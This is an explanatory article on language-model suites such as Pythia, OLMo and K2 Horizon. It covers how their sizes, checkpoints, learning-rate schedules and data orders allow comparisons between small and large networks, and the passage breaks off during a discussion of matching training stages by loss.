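# How model suites with many sizes and training checkpoints connect small networks to large ones

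## What a model suite is and why researchers build one

A model suite is a family of neural networks of several sizes that one team trains by nearly the same recipe and releases together for study. The release usually includes checkpoints, which are copies of each network saved at many points during training. The networks are language models, which take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every possible next piece. The best-known suite is Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a prominent later one. Researchers use suites to follow a single effect from small networks to large ones, and from the start of training to its end.

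Researchers build model suites to test whether mechanisms found in small networks also exist in large ones. Small networks have few enough parts that a patient researcher can trace how an input becomes an answer, but most scientific and practical interest is in large networks. Finding out whether a large network has the same mechanism requires experiments, and comparing two models that were developed separately is not enough. Besides size, they differ in their training text, the order of that text, and often their architecture. If the small model has the mechanism and the large one lacks it, any of these differences could be the reason.

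EleutherAI's earlier GPT-Neo models show this difficulty. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the suite, notes that researchers commonly treat GPT-Neo as one consistent series even though its models differ in code, in how they split text into pieces, and in training data and its order. Carlini and colleagues used these models anyway in a study of memorization, remarking repeatedly that nothing more suitable existed.

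### Parameters, tokens and loss

A network's size is its number of parameters, or weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. Some of these parameters are in the embedding tables, which turn pieces of text into lists of numbers at the input and back again at the output. In small networks, the tables can hold most of the parameters. Pythia-70M, the smallest of the original Pythia models, has 70,426,624 parameters, but only 18,915,328 are outside the tables. In Pythia-12B, the tables hold about 4% of the total. Biderman and colleagues therefore recommend measuring size by the count without the tables, although the models are named for their total counts.

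A token is a word or a fragment of a word, the unit in which a language model takes in and predicts text. At each position the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, and a fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the text. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(true next token, given the tokens before it)

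and perplexity is its exponential, e^L. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens; its loss is about 2.3.

Training lowers the loss in small steps, each of which updates all the weights using one batch of text. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights after a particular step. A run is one complete training of a network from random starting weights. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, which can be the starting weights, the order of the data, or both. Runs that differ only in their seed produce different networks.

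### Heads, circuits and two standard examples

These networks are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. An attention head is a component of a layer that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, with weights that depend on those tokens. A circuit is a small part of a network's computation that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on one task.

The standard small example is the induction head. If a text contains the pair A B and later another A, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. This takes two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, B and the second A initially share no information. A head in the first layer writes into B's position the information that A came just before it. At the second A, a head in a later layer attends to the position with this information and copies B.

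Researchers first found induction heads in two-layer, attention-only models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) then argued that these heads play a major part in how large models learn from their context. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) recounts that the initial evidence came from attention-only models with one to three layers. The heads formed during training just as the models became better at using context, and removing the heads damaged that ability. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the mechanism behind the same behaviour becomes more complex in larger models, which have more layers and other kinds of component.

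The other standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). The model receives a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." and should complete it with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, does this. They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

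The circuit they found has 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. To test the circuit, the team replaced the output of everything outside it with its average over sentences with unrelated names. The circuit could still largely do the task, but it failed their most demanding tests. It also contains induction heads, which unexpectedly help to signal that a name is a repeat.

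All of this concerns one network at the end of one training run. It does not show whether a larger model trained the same way would use the same kinds of heads, or when in training the circuit formed.

### The grid of size and training time

A suite lets researchers measure both, because its checkpoints form a grid in which each row is one model size and each column is one point in training. Pythia's eight original sizes have 154 checkpoints each, so its grid contains 1,232 working networks.

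If a suite is laid out as a grid, with a row for each model size and a column for each training checkpoint, Wang and colleagues studied the equivalent of a single cell. Researchers can remove heads and look for circuits in one cell to learn how that network does a task at that point in training. A row follows one size through training, so it can show when an effect begins, whether it lasts, and whether two changes coincide. A column compares sizes at the same point in training, so it can show whether an effect grows, shrinks or reverses as networks get larger. Other differences between the models weaken that comparison, so much of a suite's design goes into keeping the rest of the recipe constant.

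Biderman and colleagues published benchmark scores that cover a small part of the grid, two columns wide. The scores are from LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply a word that is predictable only from the broader passage.

| Model | Parameters outside the embedding tables | Accuracy at step 93,000 | Accuracy at step 143,000 (end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 18.9 million | 0.214 | 0.185 |
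| Pythia-160M | 85.1 million | 0.368 | 0.328 |
| Pythia-410M | 302 million | 0.500 | 0.516 |
| Pythia-1B | 806 million | 0.549 | 0.562 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.21 billion | 0.592 | 0.616 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.52 billion | 0.633 | 0.647 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.44 billion | 0.657 | 0.673 |
| Pythia-12B | 11.3 billion | 0.684 | 0.705 |

Over the last third of training, the two smallest models got worse while the six larger ones improved. Either column alone would show only the familiar pattern that larger models do better, and the top row alone would suggest that the last third of training does harm. The reported uncertainty on each figure is about 0.006, so the small models' drops of 0.029 and 0.040 are unlikely to be noise from the test. They could still be accidents of particular runs, but a second copy of the suite, trained on slightly different data, shows drops at the same two sizes.

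### Pythia as the model case

Biderman and colleagues defined Pythia by three properties: its models span several orders of magnitude in size, they all train on the same data in the same order, and the data and intermediate checkpoints are public. When the team surveyed the field in 2023, they found no other public suite with all three. Later suites, such as LAION's *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01*, also publish intermediate checkpoints at several sizes.

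The eight original models have nominal sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Excluding the embedding tables, the largest has about 600 times as many parameters as the smallest. EleutherAI added 14M and 31M models in November 2023 at researchers' request. Every model trains for 143,000 steps, each on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens (2,097,152 tokens), for a total of about 300 billion tokens.

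The checkpoint schedule, as the model card EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* lists it, has three parts:

- step 0, the untrained network with its random starting weights;
- steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling up to 512;
- every 1,000th step from 1,000 to 143,000.

The doubling steps are meant to catch early changes that a fixed spacing of 1,000 steps would miss. But late checkpoints are still 2.1 billion tokens apart, and there are none between steps 512 and 1,000, so researchers can't tell exactly when an effect within one of these gaps arose. The first version of Pythia had none of the early checkpoints. EleutherAI retrained the whole suite to add them and to remove some inconsistencies between sizes, which doubled the total computing time to 544,280 hours on A100 graphics processors.

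Pythia mostly uses the same training recipe for all its models instead of tuning it for the best performance at each size. If the recipe changed along with size, researchers couldn't tell which of the two caused a difference between models. All the models use the same batch size, which was four to eight times what was then standard for models below a billion parameters, despite a common belief that small models fail to train properly on large batches. They also run the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in parallel instead of one after the other, although earlier papers had reported that this hurts models below 6 billion parameters. The small models still trained without trouble, and the suite performed about as well as Meta AI's OPT models of the same sizes. The recipe isn't identical across sizes, however. The learning rate, for example, varies.

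### Tying a checkpoint to its text

The training text is the Pile, an 825-gigabyte English collection from 22 sources that include scientific papers, web pages, books and computer code. EleutherAI trained each of the eight sizes twice, once on the original Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. The second copy has 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it go through it about one and a half times. Researchers can compare two networks of the same size to see how duplicates in the training text affect a model. They can also study the effect of repeating text by comparing checkpoints of a model trained on the second copy from before and after roughly step 98,700, where the second pass begins. Biderman and colleagues found that removing duplicates did not clearly improve benchmark scores, and they found no sign that the second pass lowered them.

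To know what a given checkpoint has learned from, researchers need to know which parts of the corpus the model had seen by then. The undeduplicated Pile has 334 billion tokens, but the models train on only 300 billion, so some of it may never have reached them. EleutherAI therefore published the data files in their shuffled order, along with a small program called the batch viewer. The project's README, which Ecosyste.ms keeps a copy of, describes how it works. The user enters a first and a last step and gets back the exact token sequences that the models received between them. Researchers can thus identify all 3,072,000 sequences that a checkpoint at step 3,000 was trained on.

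The team's memorization experiment shows why a public data order is useful. Several of the authors had expected a network to memorize more of the text from late in training, since it has had less time to absorb that text into anything more general. They gave models the first 32 tokens of training sequences and counted a sequence as memorized if the model correctly produced the next 32. The authors say the choice of 32 was largely arbitrary. In the 12B model, the memorized sequences closely followed a Poisson process when arranged in training order, meaning that they occurred at a steady average rate throughout. A sequence's place in the order therefore seemed to have little effect on whether the model memorized it. The expectation was reasonable, and nobody outside the laboratory could have tested it without a public data order.

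The same record let them count how often a term had occurred before each checkpoint, and rerun the end of training with altered pronouns.

### What earlier releases lacked

The suites before Pythia each covered only part of the grid of sizes and checkpoints. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 runs of BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks in a text. The runs differed only in starting weights and data order. The researchers worried that a finding about one released network might not hold for others trained by the same procedure. The release suits that problem well, but it has only one model size, and only five of the runs come with intermediate checkpoints, 28 for each.

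Two months later, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2021) announced ten GPT-2 models, five seeds at each of two sizes, with 610 checkpoints per run, a finer record of training than Pythia's. At first the center posted only a small subset publicly because the full set came to 22 terabytes, but its *Download Models* page later offered checkpoints through a public repository. The two sizes, 124 and 355 million parameters, differ by a factor of less than three, which is too narrow a range to establish any trend with size.

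OPT covers a wider range of sizes than these two suites. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, trained models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, well beyond Pythia's largest. But the batch size differs between models, with half a million tokens for the two smallest, 4 million for those with 13 and 30 billion parameters, and 2 million for the two largest. When the loss of the largest model diverged, the engineers also lowered its learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. The training corpus and most of the checkpoints are not public. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, made an early study of a whole grid of sizes and checkpoints by following six OPT sizes through training, but they had to get the checkpoints from Zhang, Roller and colleagues.

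Pythia covers a range of sizes, but its makers trained only one network per size and data set, having estimated that 25 random seeds would cost about 10 million dollars in computing. A difference between two sizes in the original suite can therefore reflect size, chance, or both. Van der Wal and six co-authors (2025) have since added nine seeds at each of five sizes, but only up to 410 million parameters.

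## What the released suites keep the same across sizes, and what they do not

By the end of 2026, researchers could choose from about ten public releases with training checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI had released OLMo, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. LLM360, a project for publishing the full history of a model's training, had released Amber, Crystal and the much larger K2-V2. Hugging Face, which hosts most of these files, had released the SmolLM models, and a group of Swiss universities had released Apertus. Researchers at Cambridge had released Pico, a set of small networks for studying how training proceeds. LAION's open-sci-ref covers several sizes and training corpora. The newest release is K2 Horizon, built by the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi.

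Most of these teams published their training history, but their main goal was to build good models, so they changed more from one size to the next than EleutherAI did with Pythia.

| Suite | Sizes | Training tokens | First checkpoint and spacing | Data and order across sizes | Runs per size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M to 12B (ten) | 300 billion | Step 0, doubling to step 512, then every 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens) | Same data, same order | One; ten at the five smallest sizes |
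| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 4 to 6 trillion | Roughly every 1,000 steps of the main stage | Same main mixture, different batch sizes | One main run |
| OLMo 3 | 7B, 32B | About 5.9 trillion for the 7B | None from the earliest phase | Similar data, order not matched | One main run |
| LLM360 Amber | 7B | 1.3 trillion | 360, evenly spaced | Only one size | One |
| LLM360 Crystal | 7B | 1.4 trillion | 143 across three data stages | Only one size | One |
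| LLM360 K2-V2 | 70B | 12 trillion | At intervals through training | Only one size | One |
| SmolLM2 and SmolLM3 | 135M to 3B | 2 to 11 trillion | For SmolLM3, every 40,000 steps (94 billion tokens) | Neither | One |
| Apertus | 8B, 70B | 15 trillion | At wide intervals | Same data, different batch sizes | One |
| open-sci-ref | 0.13B to 1.7B | 50 billion to 1 trillion | At intervals in each run | Same corpora at every size | One per size, corpus and token budget |
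| Pico | 11M to 570M | A few hundred billion | Step 0, then every 1,000 steps | Same data, same order | One |
| K2 Horizon | 0.9B to 375B (six) | 5 to 22 trillion | 36 to 70 checkpoints per model, from all stages | Four sizes share a corpus, in two orders | One |

### The K2 Horizon checkpoints

K2 Horizon was incomplete when it came out. MBZUAI's launch statement of 3 September (2026) described every model as fully open, with weights, code and training data. But the model card for the flagship, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, listed only the final checkpoint as available, with the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code to follow. The card for the 32B model, *K2 Horizon 32B FP8*, listed even the final checkpoint as still to come.

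The team says it has since released the promised checkpoints. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026), its technical report, lists 380 checkpoints across the six models, each linked to its own revision on Hugging Face. They come from every stage of development, including the fine-tuning after the main training run, so fewer than 70 per model belong to the main run. In the four models that train on 22 trillion tokens, checkpoints from that run are therefore more than 300 billion tokens apart on average, a gap longer than Pythia's entire training. During training the team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps but usually kept only one every 5,000 steps, so the public set is much coarser than the one the developers worked from.

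### Which questions each suite can answer

Only Pythia has closely spaced checkpoints from the very start of training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models assign more probability to a correct word form, such as "books" after "I love", than to an incorrect one. For both Pythia-70M and Pythia-12B, the probabilities began to move by about 100 million tokens, before step 48. The change is visible because Pythia has checkpoints at steps 32 and 64. OLMo 3 has no public checkpoints from that phase, so the researchers could follow only the later part of its curve. Pico has a checkpoint at step 0, but its next one comes after 2 billion tokens, too late to show when the change began.

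Pythia, Pico and open-sci-ref are best suited to studying trends with size, because each has at least four sizes trained on common data. OLMo 2 goes up to 32 billion parameters, but its models have seen different amounts of text at the same training step, depending on their size. Apertus has two sizes, which is enough to find a difference but not to establish a trend. Amber, Crystal and K2-V2 come in one size each, so they can only show change over time. Crystal's training text also shifts from ordinary prose towards code, so a new ability may come from the new text rather than longer training. In SmolLM, size, amount of text and data mixture all change together. Open-sci-ref is the best of these suites for testing whether an effect depends on the corpus, because it has the same sizes trained on eight different corpora.

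Only the releases trained on trillions of tokens can be used to study very long training. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues compared one of them, OLMo 3, with Pythia on another test, in which a model sees ten words and should pick the three most different in meaning. In one example list, the probability of the best answer rose during OLMo 3's training but not during Pythia-70M's or Pythia-12B's. The researchers attribute the difference to OLMo 3 having seen roughly 19 times more tokens. They may be right, but the corpus and architecture also differ, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra tokens. Across all sixteen lists, neither OLMo 3 nor Pythia ended up favouring the most different words by much more than chance.

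K2 Horizon allows a cleaner comparison at larger sizes. The 7B and 32B models received identical batches at every step, and so did the 3.7B and the 36B. The second pair is better suited to studying sparsity than size, because the 36B is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token (here about 4.7 billion of 36 billion). The smallest and largest of the six models fall outside these comparisons because the 0.9B has its own vocabulary and a shorter training run, and the team changed the 375B's data mixture midway through training.

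### Equal tokens are not equal training

Even in Pythia, where every model is trained on the same data in the same order, several things vary with size. The settings below come from Biderman and colleagues, and the tokens per parameter and total number of heads are calculated from them. Width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Peak learning rate (× 10⁻⁴) | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Heads in total |
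|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 15,850 | 10.0 | 6 | 512 | 8 | 48 |
| Pythia-160M | 3,530 | 6.0 | 12 | 768 | 12 | 144 |
| Pythia-410M | 990 | 3.0 | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 384 |
| Pythia-1B | 370 | 3.0 | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 128 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 250 | 2.0 | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 384 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 120 | 1.6 | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 47 | 1.2 | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Pythia-12B | 26 | 1.2 | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 1,440 |

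All eight models see the same 300 billion tokens, but the smallest has about 600 times more text per parameter than the largest. The usual yardstick for this ratio comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022). In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they trained more than 400 networks to find how best to divide a fixed computing budget between parameters and tokens. The cost of training is roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, and they modelled the final loss as

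L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no amount of size or data would remove. The second term is the penalty for a finite network, and the third is the penalty for finite data. Minimizing L with the product ND held fixed gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β. When the two exponents are close, the best split of the budget makes the two penalties about equal. In practice this came to around 20 tokens per parameter.

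Later work has mostly confirmed that figure while correcting how Hoffmann and colleagues reached it. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data from a published plot and found that the original values for A, B and the exponents fitted it badly. Their own fit agrees with about 20 tokens per parameter. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) traced an earlier, very different recommendation to its accounting of last-layer compute, its warmup setting and its optimizer tuning. Correcting these brought their result close to that of Hoffmann and colleagues. The ratio is still a rule of thumb, since it depends on the corpus and on which parameters one counts. Counting the embedding tables lowers Pythia-70M from 15,850 tokens per parameter to about 4,260 and barely changes the ratio for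 Pythia-12B.

With the values from Besiroglu and colleagues and total parameter counts, the corrected formula gives Pythia-70M a penalty of about 0.90 for its size and 0.13 for limited data at the end of training. For Pythia-12B, the penalties are 0.15 and 0.13. The formula was fitted to another corpus, so the exact numbers do not carry over to Pythia, but the pattern should. The smallest model had little left to gain from more text, while the largest was near the balance point between size and data.

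A difference between the smallest and largest models in the suite could therefore come from size or from the amount of training text per parameter. The two smallest models, whose LAMBADA scores fell late in training, also had by far the most text per parameter.

If every model in a suite is trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, the larger models see more text. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) trained their own networks of 124 and 405 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger saw more than three times as much text. No suite can hold both the ratio and the amount of text fixed as size changes. K2 Horizon has a smaller spread in tokens per parameter because its models span a narrower range of sizes. Its 3.7B model ends with about 5,800 tokens per parameter and its 32B model with about 680.

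### The learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. Larger networks usually need a lower one, and Pythia's peak rate falls from 10 × 10⁻⁴ for the 70M model to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for the 12B. If internal structure forms more slowly in the 12B than in the 70M, the smaller updates may be part of the reason.

For a fair comparison, it makes more sense to give each size a learning rate that suits it equally well than to give them all the same one. A rate that suits the 70M could make the 12B diverge, and one that suits the 12B would leave the 70M undertrained in its early steps. Choosing a rate for each size requires knowing how the best rate depends on size. *K2-Horizon* measured this with a series of small dense models and found that the best rate fell roughly as one over the square root of the parameter count. All six production models follow the rule fairly closely.

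Pythia's learning rate falls by a factor of 8 from its smallest model to its largest, but under the K2 Horizon rule it should fall by a factor of about 24. If the rule holds for Pythia's architecture and batch size, which nobody has shown, the 12B model trained at a rate about three times higher, relative to its best value, than the 70M model did.

The K2 Horizon team also adjusted weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights and so determines how quickly the influence of their earlier values fades. They made the time this takes, as a share of the whole run, proportional to one over the square root of tokens per parameter. The loss curves of the four models trained on the shared corpus then had nearly the same shape after the team divided each curve by its own final value. This division guarantees only that the curves meet at the end, but their earlier parts also match closely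 across models including a dense 3.7B, a dense 32B and a sparse 36B. Some of the apparent difference in pace between small and large models may therefore come from settings that do not suit every size equally. This evidence concerns only total loss, however, and a single mechanism could still form at different points in training.

In Pythia, the 410M and 1B models share a peak learning rate, as do the 6.9B and 12B models, so comparisons within these two pairs avoid the problem. The second pair is better because the first has other problems.

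### Depth, width and heads

Pythia-1B has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia-410M outside the embedding tables, but it has 16 layers instead of 24 and half as many attention heads in each layer. Its total of 128 heads is lower than the 144 in Pythia-160M. Each head has 256 dimensions (the model's width divided by the number of heads per layer), compared with 64 in the three smaller models and 80 to 128 in the larger ones.

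These differences can distort the comparisons across sizes that suites are meant to support. If a researcher counts the induction heads in each model and plots the count against size, it may well dip at 1B because that model has fewer heads in total. The share of heads that are induction heads may jump for the same reason. One large head in the 1B might also do the work that several smaller heads share in other models. Effects that need several layers in sequence have a similar problem, since the 410M has more layers than the 1B.

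A suite with only one shape per size cannot show whether shape matters for a given effect. McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) built *Gemstones* to vary width and depth separately. It has 22 main models of up to 2 billion parameters, ranging from very shallow and wide to very deep and narrow. Its more than 4,000 checkpoints include some from extra runs with other learning rates or with a rate that decayed at the end. The researchers used the suite to fit formulas that predict loss from width and depth, whereas earlier formulas had used only the parameter count.

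In *Gemstones*, the recommended balance between parameters and tokens changed markedly depending on which models and checkpoints were included in the fit, and on choices such as how to treat the learning rate. A researcher who trained only wide models could reach a different recommendation from one who trained only deep models. *Gemstones* measures loss and benchmark performance, so it does not show that circuits are equally sensitive. But the relation between size and loss averages over everything a model does and still depends this much on the shapes of the models sampled, so there is little reason to expect that a particular mechanism would not depend on them.

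K2 Horizon offers a partial check at larger sizes. Its 3.7B and 7B models both have 36 layers and 32 heads per layer, but the 7B is wider and received its data in a different order. The 7B and 32B models received their data in the same order but differ in depth, width and number of heads. Neither pair isolates one factor, but an effect that differs between the 7B and 32B models and not between the 3.7B and 7B models would point towards depth.

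### Number formats and loss spikes

Pythia-1B was also trained in a different number format from the other models. EleutherAI trained the others in fp16, a 16-bit format known as half precision, but switched to bfloat16, another 16-bit format, for the 1B after its loss spiked late in an fp16 run and did not recover. The largest number fp16 can represent is 65,504. A larger value becomes infinite and spoils the calculations that follow. Bfloat16 uses more of its bits for range and fewer for precision, so it can represent much larger values but rounds more coarsely.

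Nobody has shown that this changed what Pythia-1B learned. It is still safer to check whether a trend across the suite holds without that model, because its shape and number format both differ from those of its neighbours. The format can also matter when researchers run the models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) ran every Pythia model in 32-bit precision because of a known problem with the fp16 training.

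In other suites, engineers often respond to a loss spike by returning to an earlier checkpoint and continuing from there. They did this 29 times in the first phase of training K2 Horizon's flagship. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500 and spiked again at almost the same place, and most further attempts failed in the same way until an engineer went back to step 196,000. Over the full 7B run, engineers went back 43 times, once by more than 22,000 steps. For the 3.7B model, they went back once. The released checkpoints therefore leave out the discarded training, and the amount discarded differs greatly between sizes but doesn't consistently rise or fall with size.

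### Missing and mislabelled files

Some Pythia-2.8B checkpoints are mislabelled, and researchers normally trust the label when they load a checkpoint. Oh and colleagues found that the files labelled as steps 54,000 to 64,000 are byte-for-byte copies of the final model, and that one outdated file is attached to 77 different labels. Anyone who plotted a measurement across training without knowing this would see it jump to its final value a little over a third of the way through and then fall back, which looks just like a transient effect, one that appears during training and later disappears.

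An earlier study, *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), measured how strongly models remember text from different points in training. It left out the 2.8B model because that model's checkpoints did not seem to match the published data order. Mislabeled checkpoints would have invalidated its results, since its method depends on knowing whether a model had already seen a given passage. Such errors might barely affect studies that only average over many checkpoints.

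Comparing the checkpoint files' checksums finds exact duplicates in minutes. A wrong file that doesn't duplicate another is harder to spot, but its loss on a fixed text will usually differ noticeably from that of neighbouring checkpoints. Researchers should run these checks before trying to explain any sudden change that appears only in Pythia-2.8B.

### Why a mid-run checkpoint is not a finished model

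It is natural to treat the checkpoint at half of a run as the model that half as much training would have produced. With Pythia this is wrong, because of how the learning rate changes over time. After a short warmup, in which the rate rises from near zero, Pythia follows a cosine schedule:

η(t) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T))

Here t is the current step, T is the planned length of the run, and the minimum learning rate is a tenth of the peak. Halfway through the run, the rate is 55% of its peak. A run planned to be half as long would have reached 10% by the same step, so the two networks would have seen the same text but have very different learning rates at that point.

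A mid-run checkpoint tends to understate what a complete run of that length could do, because its learning rate is still high. Each batch of text moves the weights in a slightly different direction, and large steps keep them moving around a good solution without settling into it. As the rate falls, these movements shrink, and the loss drops by more than the extra text alone would explain. Hoffmann and colleagues found that planning a cosine schedule more than about 25% longer than the actual run gave clearly worse models.

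Some of the change late in a Pythia run must then come from the model settling as the learning rate falls. The rate drops from about 35% of its peak at step 93,000 to 10% at step 143,000, the two steps whose LAMBADA scores were compared earlier. The larger models' gains between those steps reflect both more text and a lower rate, and Pythia has no run that separates the two effects. The error matters more for some questions than for others. Porian and colleagues found that careful decay of the rate was not essential for recovering the best balance of parameters and tokens, though it does affect the loss.

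Keeping the learning rate constant and lowering it only at the end avoids much of this problem. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, found that such runs perform about as well as cosine ones. Any checkpoint from the constant part can be turned into a finished model by training it further with a falling rate. Suppose a team wants finished models at 25, 50, 75 and 100% of some training length. With cosine schedules, it needs four separate runs, which together take 2.5 times the compute of the longest run. If the decay instead takes up the last fifth of each run, the team trains one constant stretch to the 80% mark and adds four decays, for a total of 1.3 times the compute of the longest run.

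K2 Horizon used a substitute for the decay that takes less compute. All its models except the 0.9B kept a constant learning rate to the end of the main run, and the team then averaged the weights of the last few checkpoints, which cancels some of the fluctuation in the weights. For the 3.7B and 7B, it averaged four checkpoints 4,000 steps apart. Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging helps, though it did not fully match a proper decay. The K2 Horizon team did later lower the learning rate, over a further 1.1 trillion tokens of different text.

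Constant schedules also have a drawback. In K2 Horizon's models with a constant learning rate, between 43 and 67% of the loss spikes began in the first 40% of the run, compared with 91% in the 0.9B model, which used a cosine schedule. A late checkpoint from a constant-rate model is therefore more likely to fall close to a spike. The K2 Horizon team suspects the high rate is the reason but has not tested this. Undecayed checkpoints are also still unfinished, but under a constant schedule all the checkpoints after warmup are unfinished to about the same degree, so differences between them are easier to attribute to further training.

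Pythia's learning-rate schedule doesn't distort comparisons between sizes at the same step, because every model is then at the same fraction of its own peak rate. It does become a problem when the steps differ, as they do when models are matched by tokens per parameter. Pythia-70M reaches 20 tokens per parameter at about step 180, during warmup, when its learning rate is near 13% of its peak and rising. Pythia-12B reaches the same ratio at about step 108,000, when its learning rate is near 23% of its peak and falling.

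## When a small and a large model are at the same stage of training

Researchers need a measure of training progress that works for both a small and a large model before they can say that an effect appears earlier in the large one. Training steps work for Pythia, where a step uses the same number of tokens at every size, but not for OPT. According to Xia and colleagues, the smallest OPT model took 600,000 steps to train on 300 billion tokens, while the 13-billion-parameter model took only 75,000.

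A matching rule is the quantity that researchers hold equal when they compare checkpoints of different sizes. There are four main candidates:

- equal tokens: both models have read the same amount of text;
- equal compute: training has cost the same number of arithmetic operations, which is about 6 × parameters × tokens;
- equal loss: both models predict the same held-out text equally well on average;
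- equal tokens per parameter: both models have read the same amount of text relative to their size.

Each is a reasonable meaning of "the same stage", but they can pair one small model with very different checkpoints of a large one.

### Finding a partner for Pythia-160M

Pythia-160M has 85 million parameters outside its embedding tables, and its full training run of 300 billion tokens took about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations. Pythia-12B has 133 times as many such parameters, so it needs 133 times as much compute per token. It reached the same total compute after 2.25 billion tokens, at about step 1,074 of 143,000, when its learning rate was still rising to its peak and its induction heads were still forming.

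| Matching rule | Value for the finished Pythia-160M | Matching point in Pythia-12B's run |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tokens | 300 billion | Step 143,000 (the end) |
| Equal compute | 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations | About step 1,074 |
| Equal loss | Its loss on a held-out text | Roughly step 1,800, probably later |
| Equal tokens per parameter | 3,530 | None: the run would need 40 trillion tokens |

The step for equal loss is an estimate from the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, with the corrected values of Besiroglu and colleagues. The formula gives the finished 160M model a combined penalty of 0.80 for its size and limited data, and the 12B model's penalty falls to that level after about 3.8 billion tokens, or step 1,800. The real match probably comes later, because the formula describes finished runs and the 12B's learning rate is near its peak at that step. Anyone can find the actual match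 without further training by measuring the released checkpoints' loss on the same held-out text.

Which model looks better depends on whether they are compared at equal tokens or equal compute. At equal tokens, the 12B answers 70.5% of the LAMBADA questions correctly and the 160M answers 32.8%. At equal compute, the 160M should be ahead, since the formula predicts that its loss is about 0.14 lower than the 12B's at step 1,074.

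No 12B checkpoint matches the finished 160M in tokens per parameter. The finished 12B has read 26 tokens per parameter, a ratio the 160M reached at about step 1,074, when it was barely trained. Matching by compute instead pairs the finished 160M with a barely trained 12B, also at about step 1,074, because both calculations multiply 143,000 steps by the ratio of the two sizes. A researcher could therefore find a defensible rule for making the small model look either advanced or backward.

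The compute match also depends on which parameters are counted. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) count the output embedding table, which takes computation, but not the input table, which takes none. They also include the computation used by attention. Adding only the output table moves the 12B model's matching point from step 1,074 to about step 1,530, because the table makes up a much larger share of the small model. This change does not alter the verdict, but it would undermine a claim that two onsets coincide to within a few hundred steps.

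The OPT models show the same reversal in measured results. Xia and colleagues plotted average accuracy on a set of tasks against several measures of training progress. Smaller models consistently beat larger ones at equal compute, except for the 125M model, but larger models consistently did better at equal tokens. The equal-compute plot shows how well each size performs for a given amount of compute partway through these particular runs, while the equal-token plot shows how much each size learns from the same text. At equal compute, a larger model is also earlier in its planned run, so some of its deficit may come from a learning rate that has yet to fall.

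### The case for loss

If models of different sizes behave alike whenever their losses are equal, then loss is the natural measure of training stage, and size and training time affect behavior only by changing the loss. Xia and colleagues tested this on their six OPT models.

They first tracked the perplexity of the true next token across checkpoints at about 102,000 positions in a set of books, and fitted a line to each series. They used the lines to sort the tokens into those a model was still learning, those that had settled, and those on which it was getting worse. Around 60% of tokens fit one of these categories, and the rest fluctuated too much to classify. Tokens that had settled in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after a tenth of its training, mostly punctuation and words such as prepositions, had also settled in the larger models. But the smaller models were still learning the tokens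 that had settled in the 175-billion-parameter model.

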